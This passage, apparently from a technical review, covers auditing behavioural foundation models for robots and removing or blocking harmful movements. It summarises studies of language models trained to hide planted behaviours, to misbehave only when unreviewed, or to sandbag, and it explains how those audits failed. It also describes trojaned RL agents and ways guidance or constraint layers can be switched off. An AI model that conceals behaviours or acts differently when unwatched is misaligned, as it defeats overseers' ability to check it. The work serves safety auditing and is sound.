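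Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates, so the experiment is more useful for showing how the audit failed. Later analysis suggested that the same training method would probably have caught the other concealing model, but the team ran out of time to try it on the relevant task. The method also raised some benign models' scores. Fine-tuning a BFM could similarly teach a clean controller the harmful behaviour, so auditors need to see how clean controllers respond to fine-tuning before they interpret the result.

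Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. The test doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour.

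The agent failed to use good evidence that some tools produced, and in two thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, it never called it. A blind test of a BFM audit should therefore cover the whole procedure, including how the auditors choose what to try next. Showing that latent search can find a planted kick doesn't show that the auditors would have searched for one.

A newer method measures how quickly a model learns the suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack produced the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in both models of a pair. They then fine-tuned 5% of the parameters on open examples of the behaviour,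 and in all five pairs the model that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly than the other model. Fine-tuning too many parameters removed the difference, and fine-tuning too few taught neither model anything.

An auditor could try the same on a BFM by updating a small part of the policy network and comparing how fast different harms appear. Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and it is unknown whether it works on controllers.

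### The closest tests on reinforcement-learning policies

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of blind tests run by TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. Outside teams submitted software to separate clean trained agents from sabotaged ones, and the evaluators kept the test agents on their own servers.

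| Task | Agents | What triggers the harm | What the agent then does | Average score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid without touching lava | 296 | Five lava squares in a cross | Walks into the lava | 0.989 |
| Remember an object and go to its match | 48 | A pattern of wall colours | Goes to the wrong object | 0.947 |
| Drive a simulated wheeled robot to a target | 80 | Other moving objects flank or follow it | Drives at an obstacle | 0.950 |

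AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen sabotaged agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, so these results are very good. They show that blind tests can detect behaviours that appear only in certain states.

But the task was easier than an audit. The teams had labelled examples of clean and sabotaged agents, and could submit new versions about twice a day. Their software only had to score each agent, not find the trigger or the harm. The averages also leave out detectors that missed a minimum standard. In the wheeled-robot round, detectors correctly classified 94% of agents whose success rate on one of their environments was below 98.5%, and 84% of agents with a higher rate. If the same holds for BFMs, better controllers will be harder to audit.

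To check that the audit finds accidental harm, the training team can plant ordinary engineering mistakes. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *muPRL*, collected real faults from reinforcement-learning software and injected similar ones into agents, which let them tell strong sets of tests from weak ones. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that tests in modified environments caught some faults that tests in the training environment missed, which is a good reason to include changed floors and loads in a blind test.

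None of these agents takes a latent vector as input, and the searches for this topic found no blind test of a policy that does.

### What a latent vector changes

In a BFM, a planted behaviour occupies a region of the sphere of vectors, and the training team's choice of region can largely determine the detection rate. With 1,000 random runs, an auditor is almost certain to find a behaviour that occupies 1% of the sphere but has about a 10% chance of finding one that occupies 0.01%. The training team should therefore measure what share of random vectors produces each planted behaviour and publish the figures with the results. It should also check what neighbouring vectors produce. If a kick appears suddenly amid ordinary walking, latent search has no gradual improvement to follow, and the planted behaviour may be harder to find than any that arises naturally.

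Comparing controllers is also harder than comparing language models, which can be given the same sentence with the same meaning. The same 256 numbers can select different motions in two separately trained BFMs, so auditors would have to compare the controllers' responses to the same pose or reward. Taylor and colleagues barred their audit team from comparing the untrusted models with one another because a real auditor often has only one model to examine, and the same rule would make sense for controllers.

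A clean BFM is also hard to produce, because a controller can learn movements that are not in its recordings. The training team should search its supposedly clean controllers for longer than the auditors will, and relabel any that turn out to have the harm. If the auditors report a harm that nobody planted and the referee can reproduce it, it counts as a discovery rather than a false alarm.

Real false alarms can come from simulator glitches, badly written harm predicates, or luck. Suppose a vector must cause a harm in at least 80% of runs to meet the standard, and the auditors accept any vector that causes it in all 20 fresh runs. A vector with a true rate of 70% passes with probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. But if they test 1,000 such vectors, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes. The referee can catch most vectors that pass by luck by rerunning each reported vector another 20 times.

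### Planted and natural behaviours

The 90% detection rate in the example may not apply to behaviours that nobody planted, because the interval covers only random variation in sampling behaviours of the planted kinds. In AuditBench, average success on the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers planted the behaviours and trained the models to hide them.

The training method can change which audit technique works best. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tried to recover suppressed abilities from two versions of a language model. One had a password lock, and the other had undergone "circuit breaking", training that disrupts the internal activity behind a skill. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% accuracy on the password-locked version and 27% on the circuit-broken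 one. Full fine-tuning gave 28% on the password-locked version and 58% on the circuit-broken one.

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models with planted facts or habits and found signs of the planting in their internal activity. A behaviour that emerges during broad pretraining might leave no such signs.

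Older work on backdoors, hidden triggers that change a network's output, provides more direct evidence. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for natural backdoors, those that arise without sabotage, in 56 ordinary models. Existing scanners, designed mainly for planted backdoors, found at most 65, while detectors built for the study found 315. An auditor who relied on the scanners' success with planted backdoors would have badly overestimated how many natural ones they catch.

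The bias can also go the other way, since a training team trying to fool the auditors may hide a behaviour better than chance would. It's unclear which effect would be larger for a BFM. A low detection rate is still a good reason to distrust an audit, because the auditors have missed behaviours known to be present. A high rate is weaker evidence that they would find behaviours that arose naturally.

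Auditors can partly avoid the problem by testing on natural behaviours. Kane and colleagues did this with a language model that sometimes falsely says it has run code. Other researchers had already found this behaviour through a large search. For a BFM, two teams could audit the same unaltered controller separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 30 harmful behaviours, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the harmful behaviours, there are about 20/0.4 = 50 in total. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the behaviours that are easiest to detect.

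## Preventing, removing and blocking harmful behaviours

A developer who finds a dangerous kick in a controller can train a new controller that is less likely to learn it, edit the kick out of the existing network, or leave the network unchanged and stop the robot whenever it starts to kick. Researchers have tried all three approaches, but mostly on simple simulated bodies and robot arms rather than humanoid BFMs.

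### What unguided training picks up

Without guidance, skill discovery readily learns movements that could damage a robot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that a simulated four-legged robot trained with METRA moved mostly by rolling. They also list tripping and entering hazardous areas, such as pitfalls, among the behaviours such methods can learn. In one test they declared the left half of the floor hazardous, and METRA's skills spread over both halves because it rewards distance regardless of hazards.

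These bodies had no recordings of human movement to imitate, so we can't infer from the results how often a humanoid BFM would roll or trip.

### Guidance from eight videos

DoDont, the remedy that Kim and colleagues proposed, was an early attempt to steer skill discovery with examples. It starts with a few videos of wanted behaviour and a few of unwanted behaviour. A network learns to tell them apart, and outputs a rating p̂ between 0 and 1 for each step from one state to the next. Training then multiplies METRA's reward by the rating:

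$$r=\hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z$$

A step rated 0.9 keeps nine tenths of its reward, and a step rated 0.1 keeps one tenth. The robot still gets more reward for travelling further, but it no longer benefits from rolling.

According to the abstract, fewer than eight videos are enough, but the standard set-up used exactly eight, four good examples and four bad ones. When the good videos showed running and the bad ones showed random movement, the four-legged robot learned to run upright, including in directions that no video showed. Even one video of each kind produced some running. The bad examples mattered, because training went much worse when the rating could not fall below one half. In a separate test where the bad videos showed rolling or flipping, the robot learned to run while avoiding those movements.

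Producing even eight videos can take a lot of work. To film a running robot, Kim and colleagues first trained a controller on the running reward for more than two million steps. They acknowledge that suitable videos are hard to get outside the laboratory.

They also applied the rating to HILP, the zero-shot method that arranges states by travel time. Over 32 combinations of task and dataset, this version scored higher overall than FB and plain HILP. All the tasks were ordinary, so the result doesn't show that a harmful request would have failed. The rating makes a bad movement unrewarding only during training, and a user who later asks for that movement supplies a new reward.

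### Guidance from preferences

People can also guide training by comparing movements. In Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), which Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, introduced, a person sees two short runs and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that explains these choices. If the learned rewards add up to $R_A$ over run A and $R_B$ over run B, the model's probability that the person prefers A is

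$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give 88%. Training then adds the learned reward to the reward for travelling:

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{human}}(s,a)+\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z$$

The weight α sets how much the preferences count. The learned reward applies to every step, because an earlier method that learned only which destinations people preferred sometimes reached those destinations in ways people didn't want.

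Hussonnois and colleagues tested the skills in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. A second controller chose among the skills to reach 1,000 random goals, and received no information about the hazards:

| Skills from | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD, no guidance | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN, no guidance | 23.9% | 23.9 |

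HaSD cut the hazard cost by 44% compared with LSD, and its goal rate was only one percentage point lower. SMERL, which satisfies the preferences first and adds variety afterwards, was safer still but missed nearly a third of the goals. None of these methods kept the robot out of the hazards altogether.

Most of the "preferences" came from a programmed reward rather than a person. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD was about as badly aligned as LSD. In a test with human judgements, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour, trained a reward model on them and used its outputs as the preferences during training. The results were similar but noisier.

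Hussonnois and colleagues warn that α must never be negative, because training would then discover skills contrary to human values. They don't test this, but it follows from the formula, since a negative α makes the reward highest for varied movements that people dislike. A developer who collects preferences to make a robot safer has therefore also built a score that can be used to train harmful behaviour, and should guard it as carefully as the controller's weights.

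The configurable version of HaSD, α-HaSD, raises a more immediate problem, because anyone who can set α can switch the guidance off without changing any weights. The controller takes α as an input so that users can choose their own balance after training. With α at zero, the skills looked much like LSD's and included routes through the hazards. An auditor should therefore test α at zero and below.

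### Guidance from labels

Comparisons become inefficient when people want many kinds of behaviour. If the robot should run, jump and walk, a choice between two clips often gives little information about any of these behaviours. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, replace comparisons with labels. A person watches one clip and either names the behaviour or marks it irrelevant. Hussonnois et al. prove that the chance of a comparison being informative falls in inverse proportion to the number of categories, while the chance of a label being informative doesn't fall.

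Their method, SRSD, reserves part of z for naming a wanted category c. Its reward is

$$r=r_{\text{explore}}+r_{\text{diverse}}+w\,\log p(c\mid s,a)$$

The first two terms reward new states and distinguishable skills. The last term is higher when a network trained on the labels classifies the movement as the category given by z. The weight w starts at zero and rises to one as the labels come in.

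Choosing clips at random would waste most of the labels. For a simulated hopper, only 2% of random clips fell into a wanted category. SRSD uses its own predictions to pick clips, which raised the share above half for every body tested. The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels, but with just 40, SRSD still beat ComSD, an unguided rival, without fine-tuning. In a simple navigation test, the researchers gave 400 labels by hand in about 20 minutes, and the robot learned skills similar to those learned from simulated labels.

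SRSD's scores measure relevance and task performance, not how often the robot does something dangerous. The paper showcases backflips by the cheetah and the hopper, but Kim and colleagues had used videos of flipping as examples of what a robot should not do. Whether a backflip counts as a success or a hazard depends on who labels it, and neither method can determine which label is right.

A single "irrelevant" category is also too coarse for safety, because it groups lying still with kicking at head height. A developer could add a separate category for harmful behaviours, with its own penalty.

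### Constraints during training

URSA, the method that learned skills on a physical four-legged robot, uses a safety constraint instead of a bonus for good behaviour. Its designers, Grillotti and colleagues, wrote a cost c(s) that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. In their walking experiments, "safe" meant that the robot stayed upright. A network called a safety critic predicts the discounted total cost of each skill, and training tries to keep it at or below zero:

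$$C(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^{i}c(s_{t+i})\Big]\le 0$$

The policy learns by maximising

$$J=(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\,V-\lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)\,(D-\delta)-\lambda_2\,C$$

V is the expected return, D is the distance between the requested skill and what the robot does, and δ is the distance allowed. Two more networks set λ₁ and λ₂ between 0 and 1 for each state and skill. When λ₂ approaches 1, the robot pursues only safety and ignores the task and the requested skill. Once the predicted cost is safely below zero, λ₂ falls and the robot pursues the other goals again.

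A limit on total cost can still allow brief accidents. Suppose the limit is zero, and a designer sets the cost at −1 for every upright state and +10 for every fallen one. A robot that spends 5% of its discounted time on the floor has an average cost of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 = −0.45, so it passes. If upright states cost zero instead, any fall breaks the limit. An auditor should therefore ask for the cost function as well as the critic's output.

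### Does the constraint hold for a vector found by search?

URSA trains on skills drawn near those in its archive, which accepts only features from safe states. The critic is therefore trained mostly on situations where the robot is already fairly safe. Someone searching for a harmful z may try skills far from the archive, where the critic has had less training.

How much this matters depends on how many numbers z contains. In the walking experiments z had two, and 4,096 archived skills are enough for a 64-by-64 grid, which leaves few gaps. With 256 numbers, even two settings for each would require about 10⁷⁷ skills. Training a constraint on BFM-Zero's sphere would therefore leave almost all of the sphere unsampled. The network might still generalise correctly to the unsampled vectors, but this would be untested. The same doubt applies to BFM-Zero's penalty critic, which also learns from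 sampled vectors.

Grillotti and colleagues have already run a non-hostile search of this kind on URSA. They disabled joints or whole legs, then searched the archive for a skill that still worked. In one real-world case, the robot recovered within eight tries. They report how well the robot walked, but not how often it left the safe states. The critic learned its predictions on an intact body, so damage could make them wrong even for familiar skills.

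The direct test is to run latent search with the safety cost as the score to maximise. If the cost never rises above zero in thousands of episodes from many starting points, that is much better evidence of safety than finding zero cost in a random sample of the same size.

### Restricting the vectors

A developer who finds a harmful vector after training could block it and its neighbours. This gives up almost nothing, because even a wide region around one vector is a tiny part of the sphere. But it does little to prevent the harmful behaviour, since a very different vector may produce nearly the same kick.

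Permitting only tested vectors is far safer than blocking those known to be harmful. But a robot limited to 500 approved vectors can no longer take new requests, which was the reason for building a BFM. The auditor would also still have to test sequences of approved vectors and any blends between them. If the features don't distinguish two requests, as when "go to room B" and "go to the person" gave the same z, neither kind of list can allow one and block the other.

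### Editing a behaviour out of the weights

Unlearning changes a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on physical robots in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They trained robot-arm controllers on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught the arm to release the cup in the wrong place and topple it. They then tried to remove the influence of those 30 and compared the results with controllers retrained on the other 100.

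One edit taught the controller better actions at the points where the good and bad demonstrations diverge. The edited arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 after retraining. But a statistical test was still perfectly accurate at identifying which demonstrations the controller had trained on. Where the bad demonstrations diverge from the good ones, the edit had closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original controller's actions and a retrained controller's.

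Another edit, gradient ascent, pushed the network away from the bad demonstrations. In one series of experiments, it hid the traces from the usual test but moved the controller's actions further from those of a retrained controller. No edit that Li and colleagues audited matched retraining in both behaviour and traces.

A leftover trace gives an auditor a reason to check how quickly the bad release comes back with a little training, though it doesn't prove that the arm could topple cups again. Removing a behaviour from a BFM would be harder than removing one from these arms, because a BFM can join harmless recordings into a harmful sequence and also learns from its own simulated experience. Deleting every clip of a kick might therefore leave the robot still able to kick. But pretraining for a robot like the G1 takes only a little over a hundred GPU-hours, so a developer can usually retrain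 with different data and check the result instead of relying on an edit.

### Constraining each action

A constraint layer leaves the controller as it is and corrects its actions on their way to the motors. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added a layer called ATACOM to two models that control robot arms. An engineer writes each constraint as a smooth function that must stay at or below zero, for example one that measures how far the arm intrudes on a box drawn around an obstacle. The layer then computes

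$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_{\text{drift}}(s)+a_{\text{err}}(s)+B(s)\,a$$

Here a is the action the model proposed. The matrix B(s) reshapes it so the arm moves along the boundary of the permitted region instead of through it. The drift term compensates for motion the arm would make anyway, and the error term pushes the arm back if a disturbance has carried it over the boundary.

On a real arm that picked up fruit, balls and other objects, every run with the layer was safe. Without it, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The layer raised the average time per task from 23 to 25 seconds, and in one task from 23 to 30. Success rates stayed similar overall. They rose in the easiest task, because the arm no longer bumped the table while grasping, and fell most clearly in the hardest task, which had up to three obstacles.

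In simulated air hockey, Tölle and colleagues tested successive versions of a second model as they fine-tuned it, running 500 episodes for each. Every version stayed within the limits with the layer, but the model kept breaking them without it, even though all its training examples were safe.

This is the best answer so far to the problem of search, because the layer corrects the action whatever z produced it. Its guarantee depends on the engineer knowing the constraints, having a model of how the robot responds to commands, and measuring the state correctly. In the experiments on the real arm, the researchers drew the boxes around obstacles by hand and used several depth cameras.

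Nobody seems to have tried ATACOM on a reward-free humanoid, which would be a harder case. An arm bolted to a table can slow down at any moment, but a humanoid may need to swing an arm fast to keep its balance. A permanent limit of 0.46 metres per second, the safe speed for the fist in the earlier example of a forearm against a wall, might prevent a bruise but cause a fall. Limits on where the hands may go also don't stop a robot from dropping a box onto somebody.

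### Filters that users can adjust

Some hazards are hard to write as equations, such as sweeping sweets into the wrong part of a table. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, turns the picture and the current view into two lists of numbers, $x_c$ and x. The safety margin ℓ is the similarity between them with a minus sign, so it falls as the scene comes to resemble the failure. The filter learns a value V that satisfies

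$$V(x;x_c)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x;x_c)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(x;x_c),\;\max_a V(x';x_c)\Big\}$$

where x′ is the predicted next scene. V estimates how close the robot will come to the failure even if it does its best to stay away. The formula takes a minimum over time, so a long safe stretch can't cancel out a brief violation as it can in an average. If V after the proposed action falls to a threshold or below, a fallback policy takes over.

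Examples labelled by a user set the threshold, so the user can decide how cautious the filter should be. In a simulated driving task, the filter kept the car out of the chosen area from 92.4% of the starting points where escape was possible. A filter trained for one fixed area managed 90.8%, so making the filter adjustable did not measurably reduce its success rate. Both filters still failed from more than 7% of these starting points, even though the simulation had only three state variables. On a real robot arm, objects came closer than the threshold in fewer than 2% of recorded states.

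AnySafe handles only failures like those in its world model's training data. It also needed 1,300 recorded trajectories, 300 of them labelled, to cover a single table. The filter accepts any picture, even a useless one, so the robot's operator, not the person sending requests, should control which picture it uses.

### Hazards that the filter can't observe

A filter can fail when its sensors don't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time with an infrared camera as well.

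The camera-only filter often stepped in before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy had not learned to lift the pan and left it where it was. Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter that received ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often much earlier than necessary.

More caution can make up for missing information, but it also blocks more harmless actions. In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Kim and colleagues adjusted two filters to let through about 12% of spills each, and both let through 14%. The filter with a touch sensor allowed 60% of harmless pours from the empty bottle, while the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

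Another suggested check needs no live trials. The researcher trains a simple classifier to predict danger from the filter's inputs, then measures how much of the uncertainty about danger it removes. For the hot wax, the classifier removed 22% of the uncertainty with ordinary images and 80% with infrared images. Accuracy alone was misleading, because the classifier using ordinary images was still right 87% of the time, mostly by recognising the common safe cases.

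An auditor could do the same with BFM-Zero's joint and rotation readings and the label "person within reach". Before contact, those readings contain almost no information about a bystander. A filter with only these readings would have to assume that someone is within reach during every movement or during none.

### Where safety belongs

One view is that developers should build safety into pretraining. The strongest evidence for it is HaSD's navigation test, where a new controller given no information about the hazards still incurred 44% less hazard cost because the skills avoided them. The effects of guidance during training are also stored in the weights, so a customer can't lose them by leaving out a piece of software. The drawback is that HaSD's skills cover less of the room as α rises, and a robot that has learned to stay out of half the floor will be bad at fetching something from there.

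The opposing view is that developers should keep the controller broad and constrain what it does. ATACOM provides the best evidence. It prevented all violations while adding about two seconds per task, and it remained protective after fine-tuning. The owner can also change the limits from room to room. How often constraints block harmless actions depends mostly on sensing. The bottle filter blocked 82% of harmless pours without touch sensing and still blocked 40% with it.

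These figures come from different robots and tasks, and nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on one controller. Still, the case for constraining actions looks stronger when the danger depends on the surroundings. An arm movement that is harmless in an empty room can injure someone standing against a wall, and pretraining can't remove the harmful use without also removing the harmless one.

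That argument holds only if the developer still controls the robot. If the weights are public, anyone can delete the constraint layer, leaving only the effects of pretraining. The experiments with DoDont, HaSD and SRSD didn't test whether a little fine-tuning could undo the guidance, so those effects may not last either. A developer who plans to publish weights should run that test first.

### Testing again after the change

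After any of these measures, the auditor should first repeat the requests that originally produced the harm. If the developer has retrained the network, the auditor should submit the same pose, clip or reward rather than the old 256 numbers, which may now select a different behaviour. If these requests no longer produce the harm, more testing is still needed, because the network may still be capable of the behaviour and produce it in response to other requests.

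A thousand random runs without the harmful behaviour are still consistent with a rate of 0.3%, so latent search is a better test. If the search reliably found the kick in 20 episodes before the change and needs 25 afterwards, the kick is almost as easy to find as before, even if every original prompt now fails. If the search needs as many episodes as training from scratch, the controller no longer gives an attacker much help. The search should run with any filter switched on, and should vary the load, the lighting and the position of objects as well as z. If outsiders can get the weights, it should run again with the filter off. The auditor should also apply the harm predicates to the fallback policy, because a robot that lifts a hot pan to protect the wax may swing it towards the cook.

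Brief fine-tuning, as in the earlier test on pairs of language models, shows whether a repair removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. If the repaired controller relearns the kick in 200 episodes and a similar controller that never had it needs 5,000, much of the behaviour was still there. The test should also include fine-tuning on harmless tasks. If a repair cuts the kick's success from 80% to 20% but also makes the robot walk badly, it may only have damaged the controller, and a customer who retrains the robot to walk could accidentally bring the kick back.
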